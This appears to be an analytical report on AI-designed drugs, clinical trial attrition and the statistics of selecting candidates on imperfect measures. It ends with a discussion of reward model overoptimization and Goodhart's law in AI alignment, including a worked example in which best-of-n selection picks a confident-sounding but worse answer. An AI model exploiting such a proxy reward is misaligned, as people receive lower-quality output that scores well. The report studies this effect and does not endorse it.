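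Dropouts add to the uncertainty. Drug Discovery and Development, a trade publication, reports that only 12 of the 18 patients on 60 mg completed treatment, compared with 88% of those on placebo. If the patients who left were doing worse than those who stayed, the 60 mg group's average may overstate the benefit, depending on how the analysis handled missing measurements. Seven patients in the trial stopped because of liver injury or dysfunction, and four of them were also taking nintedanib, an approved drug for the disease. However, *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, from PUMCH, the hospital that led the trial, describes the drug as well tolerated and says that all side effects went away once patients stopped taking it.

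Patients on the high dose who were not taking a standard antifibrotic drug gained 187.8 ml on average. This subgroup must have been smaller than the full high-dose group of 18, so the figure is weak evidence. *ERS Congress 2025*, a report on a respiratory medicine conference, gives a gain of 188 ml as the result for "the treatment group", apparently mistaking the subgroup for the whole group.

Other drugs for the disease that are not described as AI-designed have produced similar early results. The same conference report describes a Phase IIa trial of buloxibutid in which FVC rose by 23 ml over 36 weeks, while it fell by 114 ml in the control group. The 137 ml difference is slightly larger than rentosertib's, though over a longer period. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that another drug, bexotegrast, slowed the loss of FVC in a 12-week Phase II trial, but its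 developer, Pliant, ended a larger trial in 2025 after independent monitors recommended stopping.

Levels of several blood proteins associated with scarring fell in the 60 mg group, which is some evidence that rentosertib acts on the disease as intended. This makes TNIK a more credible target, but does not establish that blocking it helps patients breathe better or live longer. The Phase III trial should give a much clearer answer. The first patient received a dose in September 2026, and Insilico plans to treat about 320 people at 47 centres in China for a year, comparing the drug with a placebo. The trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results.

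### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib has succeeded in Phase III. It is a pill for psoriasis that blocks TYK2, a protein that relays inflammatory signals inside immune cells. TYK2 has three close relatives, JAK1, JAK2 and JAK3, and drugs that block those can cause heart problems and blood clots. The designers therefore needed a molecule that would bind TYK2 but not the other three.

Nimbus, a small American company, worked on this with Schrödinger, which makes software for simulating molecules. Their main tool was free energy perturbation, a physics-based calculation that predicts how changing a molecule will affect how strongly it binds. They first targeted the part of TYK2 that carries out its chemical reaction, a part that is almost identical in all four proteins. According to Schrödinger's *Design of a highly selective, allosteric, picomolar TYK2 inhibitor* (2024), the team scored 4,000 designs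 by computer and made 46 of them, and nine met the project's criteria.

Then scientists at Bristol Myers Squibb published evidence that a drug could switch TYK2 off selectively by binding to a different part of it, the regulatory domain. Nimbus and Schrödinger changed course and screened 2.4 million commercially available compounds by computer. They found three promising families and chose one because its core resembled the core Bristol Myers Squibb had published. They had a development candidate within two years. In Schrödinger's measurements, the candidate binds the regulatory domain of TYK2 more than a million times as tightly as that of JAK1.

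Zasocitinib's clinical results are strong. A Phase II trial enrolled 259 patients, and *New and Emerging Oral/Topical Small-Molecule Treatments for Psoriasis* reports that about two-thirds of those on the two highest doses achieved at least a 75% improvement in a standard severity score, against 6% on placebo. Takeda bought the drug for $4 billion up front and ran two Phase III trials. *Once-Daily Pill Zasocitinib Clears Psoriasis at Toughest Sites* (Atta, 2026) reports that they had 693 and 1,108 patients. According to Medical Dialogues' *Zasocitinib Shows Strong Efficacy in Plaque Psoriasis in Phase 3 trials*, 71.4% and 69.2% of patients taking zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. The corresponding figures were 10.7% and 12.6% on placebo, and 32.1% and 29.7% on apremilast, an older pill.

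Another Phase III trial, in 606 adults, compared zasocitinib with Sotyktu, Bristol Myers Squibb's TYK2 drug. In June 2026 Takeda announced that zasocitinib had done better on every main and secondary goal (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*). By week 16, 35% of patients on zasocitinib and 14% of those on Sotyktu had completely clear skin.

These results may mean that computational design can make a drug more effective as well as safer. The head-to-head trial is unusually good evidence for this because both drugs act on the same target in the same disease, so the difference most likely comes from the molecule and its dose. Nimbus had long argued that a more selective molecule would let patients safely take higher doses. If that is why zasocitinib did better, then better chemistry improved efficacy, and a better molecule can help in later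 trials as well as in Phase I.

The other reading is that zasocitinib faced little of the main risk in Phase II, which is that acting on the chosen target won't treat the disease. *Selective TYK2 Inhibition*, an article in Schrödinger's own publication, Extrapolations, explains that Nimbus picked targets that already had genetic or clinical support. Strong genetic evidence tied TYK2 to immune disease, and Bristol Myers Squibb had shown where to bind it. The FDA approved that company's TYK2 inhibitor, Sotyktu, in September 2022, two months before Nimbus announced its own Phase II success. Discovering that blocking TYK2 treats psoriasis didn't require AI, so zasocitinib's success is little evidence of whether AI can pick new targets, as BenevolentAI and Verge had tried to do.

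These readings are compatible. Zasocitinib is good evidence that computers can improve a molecule once the target is known, provided that the methods used count as AI, and its makers have doubts about that. According to AIAIAI.FYI, Peter Tummino, head of research and development at Nimbus, declined to call zasocitinib the "first AI-approved drug" because its discovery dates back to 2020. Slides from a presentation to the US National Academies help explain why the methods are hard to classify. A physics-based method needs no training data but is slow, while a machine-learning model is fast and can be trained on the physics-based results. Nimbus used both, with physics as the foundation.

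Its chief executive, Abbas Kazimi, treats the label as secondary. In *Evolving Drug Discovery* (Kazimi, 2026), he asks whether AI is truly new or "a more compelling description of computational approaches" that the industry has used for years. By contrast, the head of Takeda's zasocitinib programme credits AI-assisted design in a Dermatology Times interview titled *AI-Driven Chemistry*.

### Whether any AI-designed drug has been approved

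As of 18 November 2026, the FDA had not approved a drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's tracker. Zasocitinib is the closest to approval. The agency is giving it a priority review and is expected to decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). If the FDA approves it, journalists will probably call it the first AI-designed medicine, but whether that is accurate depends on whether the simulations used to design it count as AI.

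A broader definition gives an earlier date. In early 2020, BenevolentAI's software suggested that baricitinib, an existing arthritis drug, might help people with COVID-19. Large trials supported this use, and the FDA approved it in 2022. AI had matched the drug to a new disease, a contribution that Jayatunga and colleagues counted, but it had not designed the molecule or found its original target. A similarly loose definition may be why Khairil and colleagues write that a "limited number" of AI-assisted treatments have reached approval, rather than none.

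GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma from Generate Biomedicines, is also in Phase III. The company used AI to make it bind more tightly and last longer in the body, so that patients need an injection only every six months. An approved asthma drug acts on the same target, TSLP. Of zasocitinib, GB-0895 and rentosertib, only rentosertib acts on a target that AI chose.

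## Why better molecules do not by themselves produce more effective drugs

Most AI-designed drugs in trials act on targets that biologists already knew. The software had to find a molecule that binds the target and behaves well in the body, and laboratories can check each attempt within days or weeks. Finding out whether acting on the target helps patients takes years and yields far fewer results to learn from. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the Phase I and Phase II records, although there is a rival explanation under which AI deserves less credit.

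### What design models predict

A prediction model takes in a description of a molecule, such as a string of characters listing its atoms and bonds, or the positions of its atoms in space. Some models also take in the structure of a protein. The model outputs a number estimating, for instance, how tightly the molecule will bind or how likely it is to damage the liver. Developers train the model on molecules for which laboratories have already measured that quantity.

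Generative models propose new molecules. One common type, the diffusion model, starts from random noise and gradually refines it into a molecular structure, as *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* explains. Prediction models then score the proposals, chemists make the most promising ones, and the test results can go back into the training data. Each prediction helps avoid a particular kind of Phase I failure.

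| What the model predicts | Where the training data come from | Phase I failure it helps to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Binding to the target | Binding assays and protein structures | The drug works only at a dose people cannot tolerate |
| Binding to other proteins | Assays on proteins linked to side effects | Side effects that have nothing to do with the target |
| Solubility and absorption | Tests in liquid and across layers of cells | Too little of the drug reaches the blood |
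| Metabolism | Tests with liver cells and enzymes | The body removes the drug too fast or turns it into something harmful |
| Toxicity | Tests for damage to genes, heart cells and liver cells | A useful dose causes serious harm |

The predictions are less reliable for unfamiliar chemistry. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (Stańczak and Niazi, 2026) cites an assessment in which models that predict how a drug sits in its protein largely reproduced arrangements from their training data and did not generalise to genuinely new molecules. But chemists discover such errors when they make and test the molecule, so a wrong prediction delays them by only weeks.

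AI protein design is advancing quickly, and its results come early in the drug development process. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes laboratory tests in which proteins designed with the company's general-purpose models showed evidence of binding to five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*, a November 2026 report by UA.News. *Latent-X* (2025) presents a specialised model from Latent Labs that generates a protein or peptide to fit a given patch of the target's surface. For one class of ring-shaped peptides, more than 90% of the designs for each benchmark target bound to it, with only 30 to 100 designs tested per target.

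Such rates depend heavily on the target. In an August 2026 experiment, Anthropic had its Claude models design 1,320 proteins for 15 targets, and 354 of them bound. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that 40% of one model's designs for a protein called RBX1 succeeded, compared with 3.7% for human entrants in a competition. None of the 90 designs for maltose-binding protein worked.

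A protein that binds its target may still not work as a medicine. It may break down in the blood, provoke an immune reaction or fail to block the target's function. Even if it does none of these, it may have no medical use. Anthropic's 15 targets included TNFα and maltose-binding protein, and a successful design for either would have added one to the same score. Humira and similar drugs already relieve inflammatory disease by blocking TNFα, but maltose-binding protein comes from bacteria and serves mainly as a laboratory tool, so blocking it would not treat any disease.

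### Why efficacy is harder to learn

To predict efficacy, a model would need many examples of targets that people had tried to drug, each with a record of whether patients improved. Shih, Zhang and Aronov (2018), researchers at Vertex Pharmaceuticals, assembled something close to this from an industry database covering 1996 to 2016. They paired each mechanism of action with each disease in which a company had tried it and found 10,480 pairs with at least one success or abandoned project. In 2,414 of them (23%), at least one drug had reached an application for approval. Two decades of work by the whole industry thus produced fewer examples than an automated laboratory can produce in a day of screening.

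Many of these examples are also of poor quality. Of the 8,066 pairs without a success, 83% had only one abandoned project, which the company may have dropped for lack of money or before any patient took the drug. A model trained on such records would learn that some targets are bad when nobody had properly tested them.

Researchers have far more data on the biology of patients, but those data are confounded. A protein may be more abundant in diseased tissue because it causes the disease, because the disease raises its level, or because patients take a medicine that raises it. Singhera and colleagues also warn of batch effects, differences caused by instruments, reagents or operators. If one hospital supplies the diseased samples and another the healthy ones, a model can learn to tell the hospitals apart and appear to have learned about the disease.

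Santoro (2026), writing in ProMarket, argues that a model can learn the rules of chemistry because people know them, but "cannot learn the rules of a disease we do not yet understand". Our lack of understanding is probably not the real obstacle, since machines learned to recognise faces from millions of labelled pictures even though nobody could write down the rules. For disease, the labels are missing. Bender and Cortes-Ciriano (2021) similarly stress in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* that drug discovery data differ in quantity and character from the data that AI has used successfully elsewhere.

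Before testing a drug in patients, developers test it in cells and animals, which gives quick results but doesn't directly measure whether the drug will work in people. Cells in a dish lack an immune system, a blood supply and most of the other tissues involved in a disease. An animal model may reproduce the symptoms of a disease without sharing its cause. For example, researchers often model idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis by scarring the lungs of mice with the drug bleomycin, but many of those mice recover without treatment, while patients do not. Cancer models are among the least predictive, according to *In Vitro Cancer Models*, partly because a real tumour contains several different populations of cells.

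The best figures on how well animals predict human results concern toxicity. *Six decades of evidence*, some of whose authors belong to groups that campaign against animal testing, cites an industry consortium's analysis. When a drug proved toxic to people in a particular way, animal studies had shown the problem 48% of the time. When animals showed no problem, people showed none 86% of the time, but the consortium's figures together imply that people showed none about 80% of the time regardless of the animal results. The letter also cites a review of treatments tested in animals, which found that about half went on to a study in people and about 5% won approval.

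### Why drugs fail in Phase II

Lack of efficacy is the most common reason companies give for a drug's failure in clinical trials. Arrowsmith (2011), in *Phase II failures*, examined 108 failures from 2008 to 2010. Companies gave reasons for 87 of them, citing insufficient efficacy for 44 (51%), strategic reasons for 25 (29%) and safety for 17 (19%). Harrison (2016), in *Phase II and phase III failures*, found that lack of efficacy again accounted for about half of the failures in the two phases from 2013 to 2015.

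Some of the failures classed as strategic were probably efficacy failures. Sixteen of the 25 involved targets that earlier drugs had validated, and Arrowsmith suggests that some of these candidates were not sufficiently different from more advanced drugs. Counting all 16 as efficacy failures would raise efficacy's share of failures from 51% to 69%. But a drug that works no better than its rivals has a different problem from one that does not work, and a better molecule may well solve the first problem, as when zasocitinib beat an approved drug for the same target.

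A company's stated reason also leaves open whether the target was wrong or the dose too low. The most useful evidence on this comes from AstraZeneca, which reviewed its own projects from 2005 to 2010. Krol (2014), in *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection*, reports that in 40% of the projects that closed for lack of efficacy, the teams said they had lacked either clear data linking the target to the disease or a well-validated animal model. That is a large share, but most of the failed projects had at least some of this support. Consistent with this, In Vivo's *Why Products Fail in Phase III* (2006) identifies a novel mechanism of action as the most important predictor of failure in pivotal trials.

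A good target does not guarantee success. Shih and colleagues found that companies had abandoned 37% of projects whose mechanism had worked for the same disease in another project, either their own or another company's. In 11% of these validated pairs of mechanism and disease, failures outnumbered successes. A drug whose biology is sound can still fail because its family of molecules is toxic or its market is crowded.

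The drug industry had already improved its molecules before the current wave of AI. In 1991, about 40% of failures came from poor pharmacokinetics, meaning that the body absorbed too little of the drug or removed it too fast. By 2000, the figure was about 10%. Shih and colleagues credit better laboratory tests and computer predictions of absorption and metabolism, the same properties that AI models now predict. They saw no comparable fall in failures from lack of efficacy, which accounted for 50–60% of failures in Phases II and III between 2008 and 2015.

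These figures are shares of failures, so if one cause becomes rarer, the shares of the others rise even if nothing else changes. The fall in pharmacokinetic failures could mean that more drugs succeeded, or that well-absorbed drugs replaced badly absorbed ones but failed later for another reason. Researchers still dispute which happened. *Six decades of evidence* reports that overall clinical attrition stayed between about 80% and 91% from the 1960s to the 2010s and was highest at the end of that period, so any gain from better pharmacokinetics was too small to lower the total. Harder diseases and stricter regulators may have offset some of that gain.

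Better molecules can still save money if efficacy does not improve, because more candidates survive to be tested for efficacy. The saving is limited because Phase I trials are cheap. Santoro gives average costs of about $4 million for a Phase I study, $13 million for Phase II and $20 million or more for Phase III. Suppose 30% of candidates pass Phase II, 60% of those pass Phase III, and regulators approve 90% of those that pass Phase III. If the Phase I success rate rises from 50% to 85%, trial spending per approved drug falls from about $167 million to $146 million, or 12%. The same proportional improvement in Phase II, from 30% to 51%, would cut spending by 32%. These estimates leave out laboratory work and the cost of waiting, but Bender and Cortes-Ciriano likewise conclude in the first part of their review that changes in clinical success rates would have the largest effect on drug discovery.

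### Familiar targets as a rival explanation

Andreas Bender, a researcher at Khalifa University, is among those who suspect that the choice of targets and chemistry deserves more of the credit for the Phase I results, and AI less. If earlier drugs have acted on a target without serious harm, acting on that target is unlikely to make a new drug unsafe. If the molecule resembles older drugs, chemists also have a good idea of how the body will handle it. Jayatunga and colleagues themselves suggested that AI companies may pursue well-validated targets and so run less risk of toxicity.

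The effects of AI and familiarity are hard to separate, because the models work best close to their training data. A company that relies on its models' most confident predictions will tend to choose well-studied proteins and familiar kinds of molecule. AI would then be improving the Phase I success rate partly by steering companies towards safer projects, and that improvement would disappear when they attempted harder ones.

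This explanation has a weakness. If the targets are familiar because drugs acting on them already treat the disease, AI drugs should also do better in Phase II, and nobody has shown that they do. But a target can be familiar to chemists and safe to act on without having a proven role in the disease in question, as TNIK was before the rentosertib programme. If the target is fully validated, the new drug has to compete with older ones, and the company may drop it for being no better, as may have happened to some of the candidates in Arrowsmith's sample. A moderate advantage could also easily go undetected with only ten Phase II results.

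AstraZeneca's history suggests that a company's incentives can also produce the pattern now associated with AI-designed drugs. Between 2005 and 2010, the company passed an exceptional number of compounds through Phase I, then saw a disproportionate number fail in Phase II. Krol reports that managers judged teams by the number of compounds in testing, so teams promoted any candidate that met minimal standards. In one project, all seven back-up molecules failed because of the same toxic effect. Young AI companies also need to show investors that they are making progress, but this would not explain why the IQVIA Institute's analysts found that they had an advantage over other small companies in the same position.

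To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare AI-designed drugs with conventional drugs that act on the same targets, or on targets with as much earlier clinical experience, and that resemble older drugs to the same degree. The Phase I advantage would be due to design if it remained in this comparison, and to the choice of projects if it disappeared. If the true Phase I success rates were 80% and 65%, the researchers would need about 140 drugs in each group, but only 60 AI-enabled drugs had completed Phase I at the latest count. A large company could get a cleaner answer by randomly assigning a set of targets to AI-led and conventional design teams, although it would wait years for enough results.

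### What has gone with better late results

Human genetics can provide evidence about drug targets that experiments in cells and animals cannot. People inherit their gene variants at conception, so a disease they develop later cannot have caused those variants. People born with a less active version of a protein have in effect taken a weak drug against that protein all their lives. If they get less of a disease, blocking the protein may help prevent it.

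Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, tested whether genetic evidence linking a drug's target to a disease predicts clinical success. They collected 29,476 pairs of a target and a disease from drug programmes. In about 7% of the pairs, studies had linked the target's gene to that disease or a very similar one. These pairs were 2.6 times as likely as the others to succeed from Phase I to launch. In most disease areas, genetic support made the most difference in Phases II and III and the least in Phase I. AI-designed drugs have so far shown the reverse pattern.

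The advantage was larger, at 3.7 times, when the evidence came from a catalogue of mainly single-gene disorders. It depended on how confidently researchers could identify the responsible gene, but not on how strongly the variant affected the disease. The responsible gene is often uncertain because studies of common diseases usually find a stretch of DNA with several genes nearby.

These results are retrospective, and in most cases the genetic evidence appeared after companies had started the programme. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* cautions that choosing targets by genetics in advance may not bring the same gain. The timing also has an advantage, since companies could not have put extra money or effort into a programme because of genetic evidence that nobody had yet. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support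 twice as likely to be approved?*, found that genetic evidence predicted later successes for single-gene diseases. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* found that trials that stopped early were less likely to have genetic support (odds ratio 0.73).

Most drugs with genetic support still fail. If 9% of programmes without such support succeed, a rate 2.6 times as high is about 23%. Hingorani and colleagues had estimated, more optimistically, that choosing targets mainly from genetic rather than preclinical studies would reverse the odds of late failure, largely because genetic studies use a much stricter threshold for a positive result. But a strict threshold mainly protects against chance findings. It does not identify the right gene or show that a drug taken in middle age can undo the effect of a variant carried from birth. Not every linked gene is a useful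 target, either. In type 2 diabetes, Minikel and colleagues found that four of 19 genes with single-gene evidence were targets of launched drugs, compared with two of the 645 genes that large studies had newly linked to the disease since 2020.

AstraZeneca's reforms are the best-known attempt by a company to act on this kind of evidence. In 2011 it began to judge projects by whether they had the right target, patients, tissue, safety and commercial potential. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) describes this "5R" framework. The company's review had found that only 27% of Phase II projects failed when the target had a known genetic link to the disease, and only 18% of late Phase II projects failed when the team had started with a biomarker (a measurable biological sign) of efficacy. The company also ran fewer projects and asked teams to explain why their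 target should matter.

The company's success rate from choosing a candidate to completing Phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. Krol's article, written partway through, reported that success in Phase II had risen while the inflated rate in Phase I had fallen. A company watching only its Phase I rate would have concluded that the reforms were doing harm.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from better targets. AstraZeneca changed its safety testing, dosing models and patient selection at the same time, and there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without the reforms. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) objects that the data cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug, and that novel biology would be a harder test.

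### Whether AI could improve efficacy too

Optimists expect AI to move on from molecules to the problems that cause late failures, but there is little clinical evidence for this. BCG, presenting the study by Jayatunga and colleagues, sees reason to believe that AI could improve Phase II and III results, and points out that many companies and universities are investing in using it to understand disease and validate targets. However, Rentosertib, the most advanced drug with an AI-chosen target, is still in Phase III, and BenevolentAI's and Verge's drugs for AI-chosen targets did not help patients. As of October 2026, Stańczak and Niazi judged that AI had not yet reduced clinical attrition.

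An earlier attempt to predict good targets from data had limited success. *Systematic interrogation of diverse Omic data*, a 2018 study, compared the targets of approved drugs with those of drugs that had failed in Phase III. The only promising predictors were the average activity of a target's gene across the body's tissues and how much that activity varied between tissues. The differences were too small to classify most untested targets, but the model predicted that 943 of them were twice as likely to fail as past Phase III targets. Being able to avoid high-risk targets would be useful even if nobody could identify the best ones.

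Machine learning may help most when it is used with genetic evidence. Minikel and colleagues linked variants to genes using a confidence score from a machine-learning model, and drugs whose targets scored higher were more likely to succeed. This contribution is modest, but unlike most claims for AI target discovery, it has been compared with the results of drug trials.

Researchers are also building more ambitious models, called virtual cells, to predict how a cell's gene activity will change when they switch off a gene or add a drug. Laboratories can produce training data for these models on a large scale. But an accurate prediction about cells in a dish does not establish whether a drug will help patients. REC-994, for example, made diseased cells look normal but did not help patients. A virtual cell could predict that kind of effect perfectly and still be no better a guide to efficacy,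 unless its developers also tested it against clinical trial results.

AI might also help to choose patients who are likely to respond, which AstraZeneca's biomarker figures suggest could matter a lot. But *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI*, an essay based on conversations with five people who work with the industry, argues that companies will rarely welcome such advice once trials have begun. Changing a trial's rules might cost $150,000 to $300,000 and take three to six months, and excluding some patients shrinks the market. The direct cost is small compared with that of a Phase III trial, so the delay and the lost sales are probably the stronger deterrents. The essay concludes that such tools must be used before the first human trial.

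The strongest case for optimism still involves better molecules. Ras proteins were a known cause of cancer, and chemistry was the obstacle to treatment. Stańczak and Niazi report that a newer type of Ras drug has lengthened survival in a randomised trial in pancreatic cancer. They credit the decisive work on Ras to laboratory science and older computational methods, so this is a precedent for what AI could do rather than an example of it. There may be many similar targets. Minikel and colleagues estimate that companies have clinically explored only 1.1% of the gene–disease links with genetic support, although some of the rest would need drugs that raise a protein's activity, which is usually harder than blocking it. If AI-designed molecules and proteins can reach more such targets, Phase II success rates could rise without better AI models of disease.

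## How selection on an imperfect measure works through a chain of tests

A drug passes Phase I mainly by being safe and Phase II mainly by working. Suppose the two properties are independent, so that a safe candidate is as likely to work as an unsafe one. Suppose also that 50% of candidates pass Phase I, 40% of those pass Phase II and 58% of those pass Phase III. If regulators approve every drug that passes Phase III, 100 candidates entering Phase I yield 11.6 approvals on average (100 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.58).

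Suppose AI makes the molecules safer and changes nothing else. If the Phase I success rate rises to 87.5%, as in the count by Jayatunga and colleagues, 100 molecules entering Phase I yield 20.3 approvals. That is 75% more than before, so AI could bring a large benefit even if the Phase II rate stays at 40%.

Developers get that benefit only if they can run more late trials. Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, compares drug development to seven lanes of traffic feeding one slow toll booth, where a fast car gets through no sooner than a slow one. If a company can afford only 50 Phase II trials, it gets the same 11.6 approvals with safer molecules. It needs to start with 57 molecules instead of 100 to fill those 50 places, so it saves only the cost of some Phase I trials. Later testing has not become faster either, and the IQVIA Institute found that the average gap between one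 trial and the next grew by three months in 2025.

### When the Phase II rate would fall or rise

Scannell and Bosley give a formula for how a test changes the mix of candidates. If Q is the ratio of good candidates to bad ones, then

Q after the test = Q before the test × (share of good candidates that pass) ÷ (share of bad candidates that pass)

With several tests in a row, the ratios multiply. For Phase I, where "good" means that the drug works, the formula implies that the Phase II pass rate depends on how differently Phase I treats effective and ineffective drugs, not on how many drugs pass Phase I overall. The table starts with 40 effective and 60 ineffective drugs and assumes that Phase II passes all the effective ones and no others.

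| What happens in Phase I | Effective drugs that pass | Ineffective drugs that pass | Phase I rate | Phase II rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each kind pass | 20 | 30 | 50% | 40% |
| AI makes both kinds safer | 35 | 52.5 | 87.5% | 40% |
| The extra drugs that pass are half as likely to work | 27.5 | 60 | 87.5% | 31% |
| Phase I favours effective drugs | 26 | 24 | 50% | 52% |
| Phase I rejects only ineffective drugs | 40 | 47.5 | 87.5% | 46% |

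The pattern in the third row could arise if companies promoted candidates they would once have dropped. It could also arise if developers judged a design method only by Phase I results. A molecule that does nothing in the body is usually very safe, so the method might come to favour weak drugs.

The fourth row applies only if safety and efficacy are linked. Zasocitinib may be an example, if its selectivity let patients take an effective dose. Choosing better targets could also raise both rates, though by improving the starting mix rather than filtering it. According to BioSpace, PitchBook suggested that better target selection might explain the high Phase I rate of AI-designed drugs. If so, their Phase II rate should be higher too. Whether it is depends on the historical baseline.

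The last row shows the highest Phase II success rate that such a lenient Phase I could produce. When only 12.5% of candidates fail Phase I, the Phase II rate rises from 40% to just 46%, even if every rejected candidate would have failed Phase II. Any larger rise would have to come from better candidates entering the trials.

Roland used the same logic to infer that the Phase I advantage is a real gain, because the IQVIA Institute found similar Phase II rates. That follows if the AI-enabled programmes and their peers started with the same share of effective drugs, since the extra drugs passing Phase I must then be as likely to work as the rest. But AI companies might instead have started with better targets and then let weaker candidates through, and the two effects could cancel out in the Phase II rate.

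The argument also needs far more data than anyone has. Suppose the Phase I success rate was 75% for the AI-enabled programmes and 50% for the comparison group. A third of the AI drugs entering Phase II would then be extra drugs that would not have got through at the comparison group's rate. If those were half as likely to succeed in Phase II as the others, the Phase II success rate would fall from 40% to 33%, and analysts would need about 410 results to detect the fall against a fixed baseline. If every extra drug failed, the rate would fall to 27%, and they would need about 100 results.

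Roland calls a fall in the Phase II rate a poor outcome for efficiency, but that depends on costs. In the third row of the table, 27.5 drugs pass Phase II instead of 20. Each extra success takes five Phase II trials, compared with two and a half for the others, and a company might reasonably pay that for a valuable medicine.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

Before any human trial, developers choose a few candidates from thousands. Scannell and Bosley model this choice by giving each candidate a proxy score (Y) and a downstream outcome (R). Both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between Y and R, written ρ, is the proxy's predictive validity.

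The two are then related by

R = ρY + √(1 − ρ²) × e

where e stands for everything about the outcome that the proxy misses, and is independent of Y. Suppose a developer tests n candidates and keeps the one with the highest Y. The choice has nothing to do with e, so the average value of e for the winner is still zero. The winner's expected outcome is therefore ρ times the expected highest score among n normal draws. Scannell and Bosley work instead with pass marks and the share of chosen candidates that turn out good, but this simpler formula follows from their model.

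| Candidates tested | Expected highest proxy score | Expected outcome, ρ = 0.3 | Expected outcome, ρ = 0.5 | Expected outcome, ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.27 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.16 | 1.93 | 2.70 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.46 | 2.43 | 3.40 |

A laboratory that tests 10,000 candidates with a proxy of validity 0.3 can expect an outcome 1.16 standard deviations above average, while one that tests only 100 with a proxy of validity 0.5 can expect 1.25. The first laboratory would have to test about 40,000 candidates to match the second, because very high scores are rare and each tenfold increase in testing adds less than the one before.

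Scannell and Bosley found that, over much of the range they studied, raising the correlation by 0.1 helped more than testing ten times as many candidates. Extra testing helps more when the proxy is already good, which under the simpler formula, with 1,000 candidates, means a ρ above about 0.53. So if AI lets a company design and score far more molecules against the same mediocre tests, the final drugs will improve only a little.

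Scannell and Bosley use this to explain a long decline in the productivity of drug research. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years. Over part of that time, new methods raised the number of molecules a chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold. Scannell and Bosley suggest that the average validity of the tests fell enough to cancel such gains. A good laboratory model of a disease leads to good treatments, so researchers move on to diseases whose models are worse. Mathematically, a small fall in validity could have had this effect, but nobody has measured validity well enough to confirm that it fell.

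### Why the winner's score is too high

The highest score in a large batch is partly luck. Suppose a test measures a true outcome with mean 0 and variance 1, but adds random error with variance 3. The correlation between score and outcome is then 0.5. The best of 100 candidates will score about 5.0, but its true outcome will average 1.25. The test is unbiased for a candidate picked at random, but it overstates the winner's outcome because the developer picked the winner for its high score.

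Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. Even if a test measured only noise, the best of 100 entries would score 2.5 standard deviations above average. A researcher who tries 100 versions of a method and reports the best score should expect some of the improvement to disappear on a new test.

Developers can mark down the score if they know the size of the error, though in practice they rarely do. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the formula for a normally distributed outcome and error, which multiplies the score's excess over the average by the outcome's share of the total variance. Here that share is 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or a quarter, so 5.0 becomes 1.25.

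*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) goes further and argues that even weak optimisation of an imperfect measure makes failure more likely. Random error of this kind does not have that effect, so something else must go wrong for more selection to do harm. In the table, more testing always improves the expected outcome, though by less than the scores suggest.

### Several tests in a row

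Scannell and Bosley also modelled a series of tests, each of which keeps the top 10% of scores. They counted a candidate as good if it was in the top 10% for the downstream outcome. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 found one good candidate for every 14 screened. Two tests with correlations of 0.7 found one for every 33, and three with correlations of 0.6 found one for every 70. The single test's final selection also had the highest share of good candidates.

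Adding a second test can even make selection worse when that test correlates strongly with the first but only weakly with the outcome. A candidate that passes both has then probably passed because of whatever the tests have in common, which may be a shared flaw. For instance, suppose the first test has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and 0.8 with the second test. Among candidates with the same first score, a higher second score predicts a worse outcome if the second test's correlation with the outcome is below 0.40 (0.5 × 0.8).

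These results all assume that candidates are independent draws from a fixed pool. Chemists often test many variants of one molecule, and 10,000 variants with the same basic fault offer much less choice than 10,000 unrelated molecules. The results also assume that the proxy is as informative about the very best scorers as about average ones. Scannell and Bosley tried other distributions and mostly got similar results, but this second assumption matters a great deal when selection is extreme.

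*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of extreme selection depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. If such errors are common enough, the highest scores come mostly from errors. The paper distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising the proxy further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

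### When more selection gives a worse outcome

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how a good proxy can lead to a bad choice. An AI model has three possible answers to a question, and training rewards a mixture of true quality and an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Reward |
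|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward tracks quality well on ordinary output, with a correlation of 0.88 when answers are weighted by how often they appear. But the third answer, which is the worst, has the highest reward. A developer who generates one answer gets an average quality of 0.74. Generating five and keeping the one with the highest reward raises the average to 0.84, because that one is usually the first answer. With 100 answers, the third nearly always appears and is kept, so average quality falls to 0.47.

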